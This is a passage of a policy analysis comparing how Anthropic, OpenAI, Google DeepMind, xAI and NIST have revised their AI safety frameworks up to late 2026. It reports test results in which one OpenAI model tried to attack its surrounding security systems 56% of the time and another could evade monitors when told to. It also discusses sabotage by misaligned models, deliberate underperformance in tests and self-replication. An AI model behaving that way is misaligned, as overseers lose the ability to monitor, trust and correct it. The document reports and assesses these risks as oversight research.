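As of early December 2026, NIST does not appear to have released a revised framework or a draft. In March, slides from NIST (2026) listed the revision among its future work, and the agency's website later described it as in progress. NIST has not made clear whether the public can comment before the new version takes effect. It could use the same open process as in 2023, but it is probably free to choose a quicker one because the framework is voluntary guidance.

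On 9 November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft report on attacks against AI systems and gave the public until 18 December to comment. A change of vocabulary went much faster. An executive order of 29 September directed agencies to use the term "super intelligence", and a NIST web page that uses the term throughout lists 30 September as its last update. Replacing a term on a web page does not reduce anyone's protection, but deleting a category from the framework might, and the White House described that task, too, as removing references.

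This is closer to open repeal than to drift, because the White House published the instruction and critics could see what it wanted to remove. A change in political priorities alone does not make it a justified correction. Drift could still occur in the details if NIST published the new version without a draft or a redline, because it could make other changes at the same time and readers would have to compare the two texts to find them.

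Such changes could have legal effects even though the framework is voluntary, because some state laws refer to NIST's guidance without specifying a version. A Texas law in force since January 2026 offers a defence to companies that discover their own violations, if they substantially comply with "the most recent version" of NIST's companion guide to generative AI or a similar framework. If NIST weakened that guide, companies in Texas could qualify for the defence by doing less.

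## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy from version 1.0 to the present

An AI company can revise its own safety policy without first showing the new text to outsiders, which a standards body usually has to do. But Anthropic keeps the versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy from September 2023 onwards on its website, so anyone can see what each revision added or removed.

The policy was the first of its kind. In version 1.0, Anthropic promised to adopt stricter safeguards if its models reached certain levels of ability. The safeguards were grouped into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-2 for the models it had at the time and ASL-3 for the next level of risk. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a blog post by Williams and Freund for the research centre GovAI.

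### Who can change the policy

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of implementing the policy, propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The Trust can advise against a change but has no stated power to block it. The company must publish each new version by the day it takes effect and record the differences in a changelog, but it does not have to give advance notice or invite comments.

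The chief executive and the officer also approve the company's risk reports, and the officer interprets the policy, so the board is the main check on them. TIME reported in May 2024 that the Trust would appoint three of the five directors by that November. A year later, the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out in *anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* that the company's website listed only four directors. A spokesperson rejected Lovely's suggestion that Anthropic could change its commitments at any time, saying the company had a defined process and applied it rigorously.

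The same procedure applies to correcting a typo and removing a central promise, but outsiders pay far more attention to some changes than to others. Version 3.0 came with a long announcement, and the person who led the work on it published an essay defending it. The website's entry for version 3.3, which rewrote a threshold for chemical and biological weapons, is one sentence long. In May 2026 the website offered redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 but not for 2.0, 2.1 or 3.0, although 2.0 and 3.0 changed the most. A redline of a complete rewrite would be hard to read, but without one, readers must rely on the company's summary or compare the texts themselves.

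### The versions from 1.0 to 3.4

The labels below describe each change relative to the previous version. They are judgements about the text, so a change marked "weaker" may still have been justified. Some changes also matter far more than others.

| Version | Main change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 19 September 2023 | First version | Baseline |
| 2.0, 15 October 2024 | Longest interval between full tests rises from three months to six | Weaker |
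| | Sixfold safety buffer dropped | Weaker |
| | Threshold for autonomous abilities becomes a prompt for more tests | Weaker |
| | Competitor clause broadened | Weaker |
| | New threshold for AI research | Stronger |
| | New reports on capabilities and safeguards, with outside expert input | Stronger |
| 2.1, 31 March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes | Stronger |
| | AI research threshold split in two | Neutral |
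| | Promise to define the next level's tests in advance dropped | Weaker |
| 2.2, 14 May 2025 | More insiders excluded from the ASL-3 security standard | Weaker |
| 3.0, 24 February 2026 | Pause commitment removed; stricter future safeguards become recommendations | Weaker |
| | Lower AI research threshold removed | Weaker |
| | Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap introduced | Stronger |
| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | AI research threshold clarified; freedom to pause stated | Neutral |
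| 3.2, 29 April 2026 | Trust can request outside reviews, must approve the reviewers and receives regular briefings | Stronger |
| 3.3, 26 May 2026 | Threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons reworded | Neutral |
| 3.4, 8 July 2026 | AI research threshold excludes steady or slowing progress | Weaker |
| | Unredacted reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all with regular clearance | Weaker |
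| | Risk Reports may describe the position up to 30 days before publication | Weaker |
| | Company must disclose that it has redacted a report | Stronger |

Version 1.0 required Anthropic to repeat its full tests whenever a model's effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold. The tests also had to leave a sixfold buffer, so that a model would fail them well before it reached a dangerous level. A model that passed could therefore grow fourfold before its next test and still be short of that level by a factor of 1.5 (6 ÷ 4). Version 2.0 kept the fourfold trigger but replaced the buffer with informal estimates of how further scaling would affect a model's performance.

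Anthropic argued that the science of testing was too immature to predict such a buffer with confidence. That is a fair reason, since a buffer that nobody can measure gives less protection than people would expect from its stated size. But Anthropic also disclosed that its tests in one area had not been explicitly designed to establish the buffer. This and the tests that finished three days late were two of the four shortfalls it reported under version 1.0, and it relaxed both requirements after missing them. Another shortfall was that some tests omitted basic ways of getting a model's best performance, such as having it reason step by step. Anthropic kept the expectation that tests would use such methods and began tracking the gaps.

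The rewording in version 3.3 is hard to classify as stricter or looser. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set the threshold at models that could significantly help a team make weapons far more destructive than the COVID-19 pandemic. The newer wording is stricter in that it also covers weapons about as destructive as the pandemic. But it may be looser in another respect, because the model must now be able to replace one of the few hundred specialists in the world whom such a team would otherwise have to recruit, and "significantly help" could have covered much less assistance than that.

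### The threshold for automated AI research

Version 1.0 had a threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep operating without human help, but none for AI research. In version 2.0, Anthropic decided that the abilities it originally had in mind did not call for ASL-3 safeguards, and made them a checkpoint for further testing. It also added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development, because such models might improve faster than the company could test them.

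Version 2.1 split the new threshold into two levels. A model would reach the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. It would reach AI R&D-5 if it could cause a "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Version 2.2 changed neither definition.

By early 2026, models were getting close to the lower level. On 10 February, Anthropic announced that it had determined Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed AI R&D-4, but added that ruling this out was becoming difficult and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to identify the most pressing risks from a model with misaligned goals and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed AI R&D-4.

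The replacement was a single threshold, which a model would cross if it could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Williams and Freund note that Anthropic had previously used this measure for AI R&D-5. The next threshold had moved from replacing a junior employee to doubling the pace of the field. Anthropic also stopped promising the detailed explanation that AI R&D-4 would have required, though it recommends that the industry make a "strong argument" for safety at the new threshold. Although the timing looks bad, a complete rewrite must have taken much longer than two weeks, and the sabotage report went beyond what the old policy required.

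Version 3.1 clarified the phrase about doubling progress, which readers had found ambiguous. Anthropic took it to mean that AI capabilities as a whole advance twice as fast, rather than that researchers become twice as productive. This test is probably harder to meet, because progress also depends on computing power, which productive researchers cannot double on their own. Anthropic said on its website that the change did not significantly alter the policy's substance, but it was a little franker in the policy's changelog, which mentions "some substantive changes" to the threshold.

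Versions 3.2 and 3.3 left the clause alone, and version 3.4 revised it again. A model now crosses the threshold in either of two ways:

- Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost.
- AI progress is running, or is about to run, at double its earlier pace, and it is plausible that automated research accounts for much of the increase.

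The second test compares progress with both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to research. According to a footnote, if computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold. Two years of such progress in one year would be an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

The July revision also settled how the threshold applies when AI speeds up research while something else slows it down. If progress without AI tools would have fallen to half its earlier pace, and the tools brought it back to normal, AI would be responsible for half of all progress but the threshold would not be crossed. Anthropic reasons that such a trend may well continue at the same rate, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. The argument is reasonable for that purpose, but it makes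 the threshold less useful as a warning of how far the company already depends on AI to build AI.

Anthropic gave a reason for each rewording, and the two in 2026 resolved ambiguities. However, the first threshold for automated research is now far higher than it was in version 2.1. This threshold also determines when other duties begin. If a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that Anthropic believes has crossed the threshold, the company must obtain an outside review of the report. Otherwise, it must obtain one only if the Trust asks.

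### Two revisions that Anthropic called minor

On its website, Anthropic describes the changes in version 2.1 as "minor updates". One of them replaced the promise to define ASL-4 in advance with a commitment to reconsider all the thresholds whenever the company upgraded its safeguards. In the changelog, Anthropic said it had "decided not to maintain" the older promise because dangerous abilities do not naturally come in discrete levels.

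Lovely's article about the change initially omitted this explanation, and he corrected it after publication to mention the redline. Anthropic also told him that the current policy did define the abilities that would require ASL-4. Lovely replied that the original promise also covered tests to warn of those abilities, and that the policy no longer described any such tests. He accepted that a company should update its framework as it learns, but wanted it to separate clarifications from broken promises and to flag any change important enough to need the Trust's involvement.

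The correction weakens the charge of secrecy, but version 2.1 still removed a real protection. Without it, Anthropic would have had to publish a definition of ASL-4 and its tests by May 2025, or openly break its commitment. In February 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that its higher levels were still "largely undefined", and version 3.0 then stopped specifying safeguards by level for future models. Version 2.1 had made this change much easier, because Anthropic had no detailed ASL-4 standard to repeal.

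In version 2.2, Anthropic amended the footnote on insiders shortly before it released Claude Opus 4. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, doubted that the change was minor. As he read it, the standard no longer required protection against employees with access to systems that process a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and people outside the company could not tell how many employees had such access. Criminals often break in by taking over an employee's account, so weaker protection against insiders could also help outside attackers.

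Greenblatt was more worried about whether Anthropic had complied with the old wording. The policy required ASL-3 security as soon as the company could not rule out that a model needed it. If Anthropic's defences already met the original standard, it had little obvious reason to lower that standard a week before the release. He allowed for innocent explanations, such as temporary measures that met the old standard but cost too much to keep. He also credited Anthropic for publishing the change, and thought that most other companies had worse policies.

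Anthropic defended the exclusion in the changelog by describing the threats that ASL-3 was meant to address. The main danger was that an unguarded model would help many people with weapons, and this was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the model's filters than from theft. The company said that relatively few employees might be able to steal a model. It added that the dangers of automated research at the AI R&D-4 level came mostly from AI systems sabotaging work inside the company, which does not require theft either.

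Greenblatt disagreed on both counts, arguing that thieves might want a valuable model for other reasons and then let it spread, and that a less careful developer could use a stolen model to speed up its own research. Anthropic's reasoning is coherent for the weapons threat but less convincing for automated research, because ASL-3 security would have to be enough until a model needed stronger protection.

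### What version 3.0 removed and added

Anthropic described the earlier policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards, which implied that it would pause if it could not make a model safe enough. Version 3.0 dropped that language. The company still commits to keeping its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals do, but stronger measures for more capable models, including security good enough to stop most governments from stealing a model, are now mostly recommendations to the whole industry.

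The pause commitment had already become easier to escape. Williams and Freund traced the competitor clause back to version 1.0, which let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to prevent it. The second version let Anthropic loosen them if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate the risk. The change turned an exception for a disaster into one for ordinary competition, and received much less attention than version 3.0.

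Version 3.0 reversed the starting point. Anthropic had previously promised strong safeguards that it could lower if rivals did not match them. It now starts from a lower level and promises to do more in certain circumstances:

- If it clearly leads the field with a model that has crossed the automated research threshold, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
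- If every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay development until it can.
- If one competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

The first two commitments apply only if there is clear or strong evidence about what competitors have built or are about to build, and Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack enough information to tell. Neither commitment would apply in a close race with one careless competitor.

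In exchange, the company introduced two documents. One is a Risk Report, due every three to six months, which must assess the overall risk from Anthropic's models and explain why the benefits justify it. If the company relies heavily on the argument that its rivals pose similar risks anyway, both the board and the Trust must approve the report, which is a useful check on competitive reasoning. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve it themselves.

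The second document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls these goals ambitious but achievable, and does not treat them as hard commitments. It promises to "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious just because the goal was not met, and to keep old Roadmaps online so that readers can compare a new goal with the one it replaced. In April 2026, for instance, Anthropic reported that it had launched its planned security research projects, and it replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects.

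### The debate over version 3.0

Anthropic said it rewrote the policy because tests had become too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, American politics had turned against regulation, and one company could not achieve the strictest safeguards alone. On the last point it cited the research organisation RAND, which considers its highest level of protection against model theft "currently not possible". Anthropic wrote that it could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to comply with them easily, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

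Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, gave his personal case for it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected some people to be upset that Anthropic was moving away from "binding ourselves to the mast". But he argued that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He said the biggest change in the new version was the move away from an implied promise to pause. He did not expect sufficient regulation soon.

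The word "always" needs qualifying because the competitor clause changed over time. Anthropic could revise the policy from the start, but the version 1.0 exception covered only an extreme emergency. The second version introduced the broader exception, which by 2026 made removing the pause commitment look like a smaller step than it was. Drift can happen this way even when the last revision is public. Critics of version 3.0 could see what it removed, but the fair comparison was with the 2023 text rather than with version 2.2.

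Williams and Freund were rather negative about the update at first but later became more positive. They thought Anthropic had three options: keep the pause commitment and fall behind its rivals, keep it and then use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. They preferred the third, partly because the second would have tempted the company to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. The old thresholds had a similar flaw, since admitting that a model had crossed one would have placed a very heavy burden on the company. They also pointed out that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguard already in place.

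Williams and Freund still saw a loss, because a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have pushed governments to act. A report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptable and then justifies a release would not get the same reaction. Anthropic also sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Williams and Freund suggested additions that would take little effort, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals or board approval before the company deploys its most capable models. They also worried that other companies would use the update as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding Risk Reports.

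Chris Painter, of the AI testing organisation METR, warned of a "frog-boiling" effect. Without fixed thresholds that force a decision, danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Risk Reports reduce this problem only if somebody compares each one with much older ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the changes to the policy since the previous report. This list is helpful but does not show how far the policy has moved since 2023.

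The argument continued into the autumn. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the campaigner Nathan Calvin cited version 3.0 and the separate compliance framework that Anthropic wrote to meet its legal duties as decisions that cast doubt on the company's commitment to safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended both as necessary for flexibility and pointed to costly choices that favoured safety, such as strict filters on biological questions and support for California's SB 53.

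### METR's reviews of the Risk Reports

The Risk Reports have produced evidence not required by earlier versions of the policy. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the second report raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in the classifiers that screen for dangerous content. Nobody had amended the policy to allow the gap, so a redline could not have revealed it. It came to light because the company now has to describe how its safeguards work in practice.

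Outside reviewers have mostly agreed with Anthropic's conclusions but criticized its evidence. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the first report, from February. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. It found that Anthropic had inferred too much from a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a "no".

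Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reached a similar verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which covers the August report. They agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought, based on examples missing from the public version, that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

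If risk is low mainly because models cannot yet do much harm, it will rise as they improve unless the safeguards improve too. Before version 3.0, the policy would have required stronger safeguards or a pause at that point. Under the current policy, a reviewer can publish a warning, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer still make the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate.

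The October review also had looser terms than the policy sets for a formal external review, in which the reviewer must protect confidential information but is otherwise free to publish. METR's agreement let Anthropic veto the whole review or redact any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and expected different terms in future.

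METR had much more access for its next assessment, published on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had revised its automated research threshold only a week before 15 July. The dispute shows why the exact wording of a threshold matters, and why it is a weakness that the company itself decides whether a model has crossed it.

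The reviewers' greater access did not let the public see more. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate safety concern as well as a commercial one. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and a table of the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. Readers therefore know what kinds of evidence are missing, but have to trust METR's judgement of that evidence.

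### The training delay of November 2026

On 30 November 2026, nine months after dropping its pause commitment, Anthropic announced that it would postpone the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller research projects would continue. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities.

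The delay is evidence against the most cynical reading of version 3.0, that a company that removes a promise to pause never intends to slow down. It is also consistent with version 3.1, which added a sentence confirming that Anthropic could pause even when the policy did not require it. But six weeks is short, and Amodei still considers a general halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". A voluntary delay also differs from a commitment because the company chooses when it starts, how long it lasts and what counts as enough improvement.

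Amodei described the new measures as first steps that Anthropic hopes to formalize over time. Until it does, the company could shorten or drop the 14-day wait without asking the board to amend the policy. The decision would not appear in the changelog, although it might appear in the next Risk Report.

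## Framework revisions at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI

OpenAI and Google DeepMind have revised their frameworks less often and in larger steps than Anthropic, which has published nine versions of its policy since 2023. OpenAI issued a beta version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and version 2 in April 2025. Google DeepMind lists four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, from 1.0 in May 2024 to 3.1 in April 2026. xAI published a draft in February 2025 and a final text that August. Revisions on that scale can strengthen some rules while weakening others.

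*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that the frameworks of all 12 companies it compares include a policy on updates. Under OpenAI's 2023 procedure, a team that wanted a change had to submit the new wording with the evidence for and against it. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of people from across the company, assessed the case. OpenAI's leadership then decided, and the board could reverse the decision. The procedure gave outsiders no role. In February 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced that a revision was coming, which is more notice than Anthropic's policy requires, but described it only as refinements to risk thresholds, mitigation strategies "and more".

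### OpenAI's rules before and after April 2025

The beta version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2023) tracked four kinds of risk: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Testers would rate a model low, medium, high or critical on each, once without safeguards and once with them. The rating with safeguards determined whether OpenAI could release the model or keep developing it. Version 2 (OpenAI, 2025) keeps only the high and critical levels and uses them to describe what a model can do before OpenAI adds safeguards.

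| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Only if the model rates "medium" or lower with safeguards | Allowed once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Harder to check |
| Further development | Only if the model rates "high" or lower with safeguards | Stops at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Mixed |
| Critical level for cyberattacks | New exploits "across all software projects" | New exploits in "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Stronger |
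| Persuasion | Tracked | Handled outside the framework | Weaker |
| Self-replication | Critical if the model can survive and copy itself with little instruction | Research topic without a threshold | Weaker |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | Research topic without a threshold | Weaker |
| Outside checks | Independent auditors review the ratings | Third parties test models if OpenAI thinks it is warranted and feasible | Weaker |
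| Evidence on safeguards | Tests of the model with safeguards | Separate report on each route to harm and how well safeguards block it | Stronger |
| Rivals' conduct | No provision | OpenAI may lower its safeguards under certain conditions | Weaker |

The change at OpenAI was smaller than Fortune (2025) made it sound when it reported that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium" risk and would now consider releasing "high risk" ones. Both versions let OpenAI release a very capable model if its safeguards are good enough, but they differ in how OpenAI decides whether they are. Under the 2023 rule, a model that could help a beginner make a biological weapon could be released only if it scored no higher than "medium" with its safeguards on, which meant helping only people who were already experts. Under version 2, the Safety Advisory Group reads a report on the safeguards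 and judges whether they are sufficient. The report may well be more informative than a rating, but outsiders cannot tell how much remaining risk OpenAI would accept.

OpenAI wrote in its changelog that it dropped "low" and "medium" because they "were not operationally involved" in its work. This is an odd description of "medium", which was the highest rating at which OpenAI could release a model. The company may have meant that only the boundary between medium and high mattered in practice.

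Version 2 made the cyber threshold stricter and the biological and chemical threshold looser. A model no longer has to find flaws in all software to count as Critical for cyber. A model that enabled anyone to create a known biological or chemical threat used to be Critical, but helping beginners do so is now only High. Version 2 also holds some baselines constant, comparing a model's help with biological weapons to the tools available in 2021 and its effect on AI research to how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024. Being only slightly better than last year's model therefore doesn't keep a model below a threshold. In a chain of medical devices, such small steps can move the latest device away from the first.

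### Persuasion and OpenAI's reasons for the rewrite

OpenAI now limits its tracked categories to risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company concluded that persuasion did not meet these criteria and that many of its dangers needed societal solutions. OpenAI would address those dangers through its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its products for political campaigning, and investigations of influence operations.

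Those measures may work, but none requires OpenAI to hold back a model for being too persuasive. The 2023 text would have barred release of a model as persuasive as "a country-wide change agent", unless safeguards lowered its rating. A campaign that swung a national election might cause no deaths and no damage measurable in money, so it would probably not meet the new severity test, however serious it was.

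Google DeepMind did the opposite five months later. Version 3.0 of its framework added "harmful manipulation", which covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. A company representative told Axios that the company had developed new tests for this, including studies with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025). OpenAI has since listed harmful manipulation among the risks covered by its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document about its legal duties.

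OpenAI gave several reasons for rewriting the framework. Its models had so far been too weak to pose severe risks even without safeguards, but it expected this to change soon, so the framework needed to put more emphasis on safeguards and less on measurement alone. OpenAI was also releasing models more often and needed automated tests that could keep up. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the new framework as sharper and more rigorous.

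Outside reviewers agreed with some of this. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, rated version 2 highest of 12 frameworks for identifying and analysing risks. They credited OpenAI for two features that were new in version 2. It stated criteria for which risks it tracks, and it divided the old autonomy category into specific dangers, such as a model that deliberately underperforms in tests. But they noted that OpenAI did not explain why the risks it excluded failed its criteria.

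### The competitor clause

If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, version 2 allows it to adjust its own requirements for that kind of risk. It must meet three conditions:

- The adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- Its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's, and it shares information to support this claim.

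These conditions do constrain OpenAI, which must announce the change publicly and cannot lower its standards to those of the rival it is responding to.

Less visibly, the framework also has the Safety Advisory Group consider the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it decides whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient. This means the risk from comparable models that other companies have already released. The three conditions do not apply to this judgement. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, which might reveal that a rival's model influenced the decision, but the company may redact or summarize what it publishes.

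### Astra and the Critical threshold

In version 2, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached a Critical level. It had not yet done so in the summer of 2026, when its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. Then, on 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a different model that it was still developing.

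OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It also halted some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run for longer. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it said it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It said it would revise the framework and involve outside organisations. Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that most of the framework dated to 2023.

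The large training run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, 27 days after the first warning.

OpenAI made these decisions under its existing framework. Its September announcement still linked to the April 2025 version, and as of early December 2026 the company does not appear to have published a replacement. On 18 November it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes the company's safeguards from training to deployment.

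OpenAI therefore seems to have neither tightened nor relaxed its written Critical rules as Astra approached them. The definition it applied in August and September matches the one from April 2025. This compares well with Anthropic, which rewrote its automated research threshold several times as its models improved. But OpenAI will write the next version when it already sells a Critical model, and it has a strong interest in a standard that this model meets.

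In practice, OpenAI tightened its safeguards considerably. It encrypted copies of Astra, monitored all of the model's tool use and introduced alignment tests that the model had to pass before employees could use it. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored work. However, because OpenAI announced these measures outside its framework, it could probably drop some of them without amending the framework.

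It is harder to judge whether OpenAI followed its rule to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. Some smaller-scale work on Astra continued under stricter controls throughout August, while OpenAI was still developing those safeguards. The company could reply that Astra was not officially Critical until 1 September, by which time the safeguards were ready. On that reading, a developer can avoid the halt by waiting to classify a model until its safeguards are finished. However, version 2 also calls for extra safeguards on models forecast to reach Critical.

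The 2023 rules would have required a "medium" rating with safeguards on, and "dependable evidence" that the model would not start Critical-level tasks on its own. OpenAI no longer gives models such a rating. Some of its evidence on alignment is encouraging. In tests that tempted a model to attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task, GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, tried to do so 56% of the time and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. Six days after the release, the company added a caution to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. Reasonable people could disagree about whether this is dependable evidence.

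It is also unclear who will draft the new framework. The 2023 version gave that work to a dedicated Preparedness team. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Twelve frameworks scored on 65 criteria

Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI offer the broadest comparison of company frameworks, scoring 12 companies on 65 criteria. They drew the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and sorted them into four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. One researcher scored the first three groups and another the fourth, on a scale from 0 to 100%, and two more checked the scores for consistency.

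The median framework scored 18%. Anthropic came first with 34%, for version 2.2 of its policy, and OpenAI second with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, xAI 16%, and Cohere came last with 8%. A company that copied the best existing provision on every criterion would score 51%, so much of the shortfall comes from not adopting practices that at least one competitor already has.

The scores are low partly because of the benchmark, since aviation has had decades to develop its methods. But vague frameworks also make weakening hard to detect. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many frameworks use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. If a company never states its limit, nobody can show that a revision has raised it. Most companies also say that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, or will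 take them "as appropriate", so there is little firm commitment for a later version to remove.

### What changed at Google DeepMind and xAI

Stelling and colleagues also compare version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework with version 3.0, and xAI's February draft with its August text. They conclude that some commitments became weaker or less specific without a clear justification. They add that outsiders cannot easily tell a legitimate adaptation from a retreat without a changelog and stated reasons.

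Google DeepMind's version 3.0 shows why a list of new features can mislead, since a framework can cover a new danger while committing the company to less on all of them. Version 3.0 covered more risks than version 2.0, and Google DeepMind (2025) said that it had sharpened its definitions of dangerous capabilities and described its risk assessments in more detail. The SaferAI researchers, who looked at how firmly the company had committed itself to act, rated its framework slightly below Meta's, contrary to other rankings, partly because of discretionary wording such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

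Version 3.1, from April 2026, seems to have reversed some of the loss. It added "tracked capability levels" in certain areas, alongside the existing critical ones. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review, judged the version an improvement overall, mainly because of these levels and a stronger security standard. It also found the new section on governance thin and the framework still dependent on the company's own judgement. Although this version appears to have strengthened the framework, it was the only one without a press release. The company instead added a notice to its September 2025 post about version 3.0.

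The order of events at xAI is more troubling. The February 2025 draft contained specific capability thresholds. In July xAI released its model Grok 4, whose cybersecurity test results exceeded the draft's thresholds. In August it published the final framework without those thresholds. Stelling and colleagues also report that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual document describing a model's tests and limits, although it had committed to sharing its evaluation results.

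xAI could say that a draft is there to be changed and that it never adopted those numbers. That is a fair distinction, and it means the final framework did not repeal a binding rule. But the draft was the only public indication of what the company considered dangerous, and the thresholds disappeared just after a product had passed one of them. The final text did have some strengths. xAI scored 31% on modelling how harm could occur, second only to Meta, because it published concrete scenarios. Its score for treating risks was 5%, the lowest of all 12 companies.

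Two comparisons cannot show how often frameworks weaken across the industry, particularly if the researchers chose them because the weakening was visible. The researchers also scored documents rather than observing practice, so a company would score well for a detailed framework it ignored and badly for a short one, even if its private safeguards were strong. They gave credit for having a threshold without testing whether it was in the right place. SaferAI also helped write the third-ranked framework, which belongs to G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates. The researchers disclose this and publish the reasoning behind every score, so readers can check whether the scores were too generous.

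### How competitor clauses could lower standards together

Stelling and colleagues warn that several companies measure their risk against that of their competitors, which could let standards fall across the industry. Suppose three companies' models together create 100 units of risk on some common scale, and each company promises that no change to its safeguards will add more than 10% to the total at the time. Company A relaxes its safeguards and the total rises to 110. Company B may then add 11 units, which brings it to 121, and Company C may add about 12, which brings it to 133. If each makes one more change, the total reaches

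100 × 1.1^6 ≈ 177.

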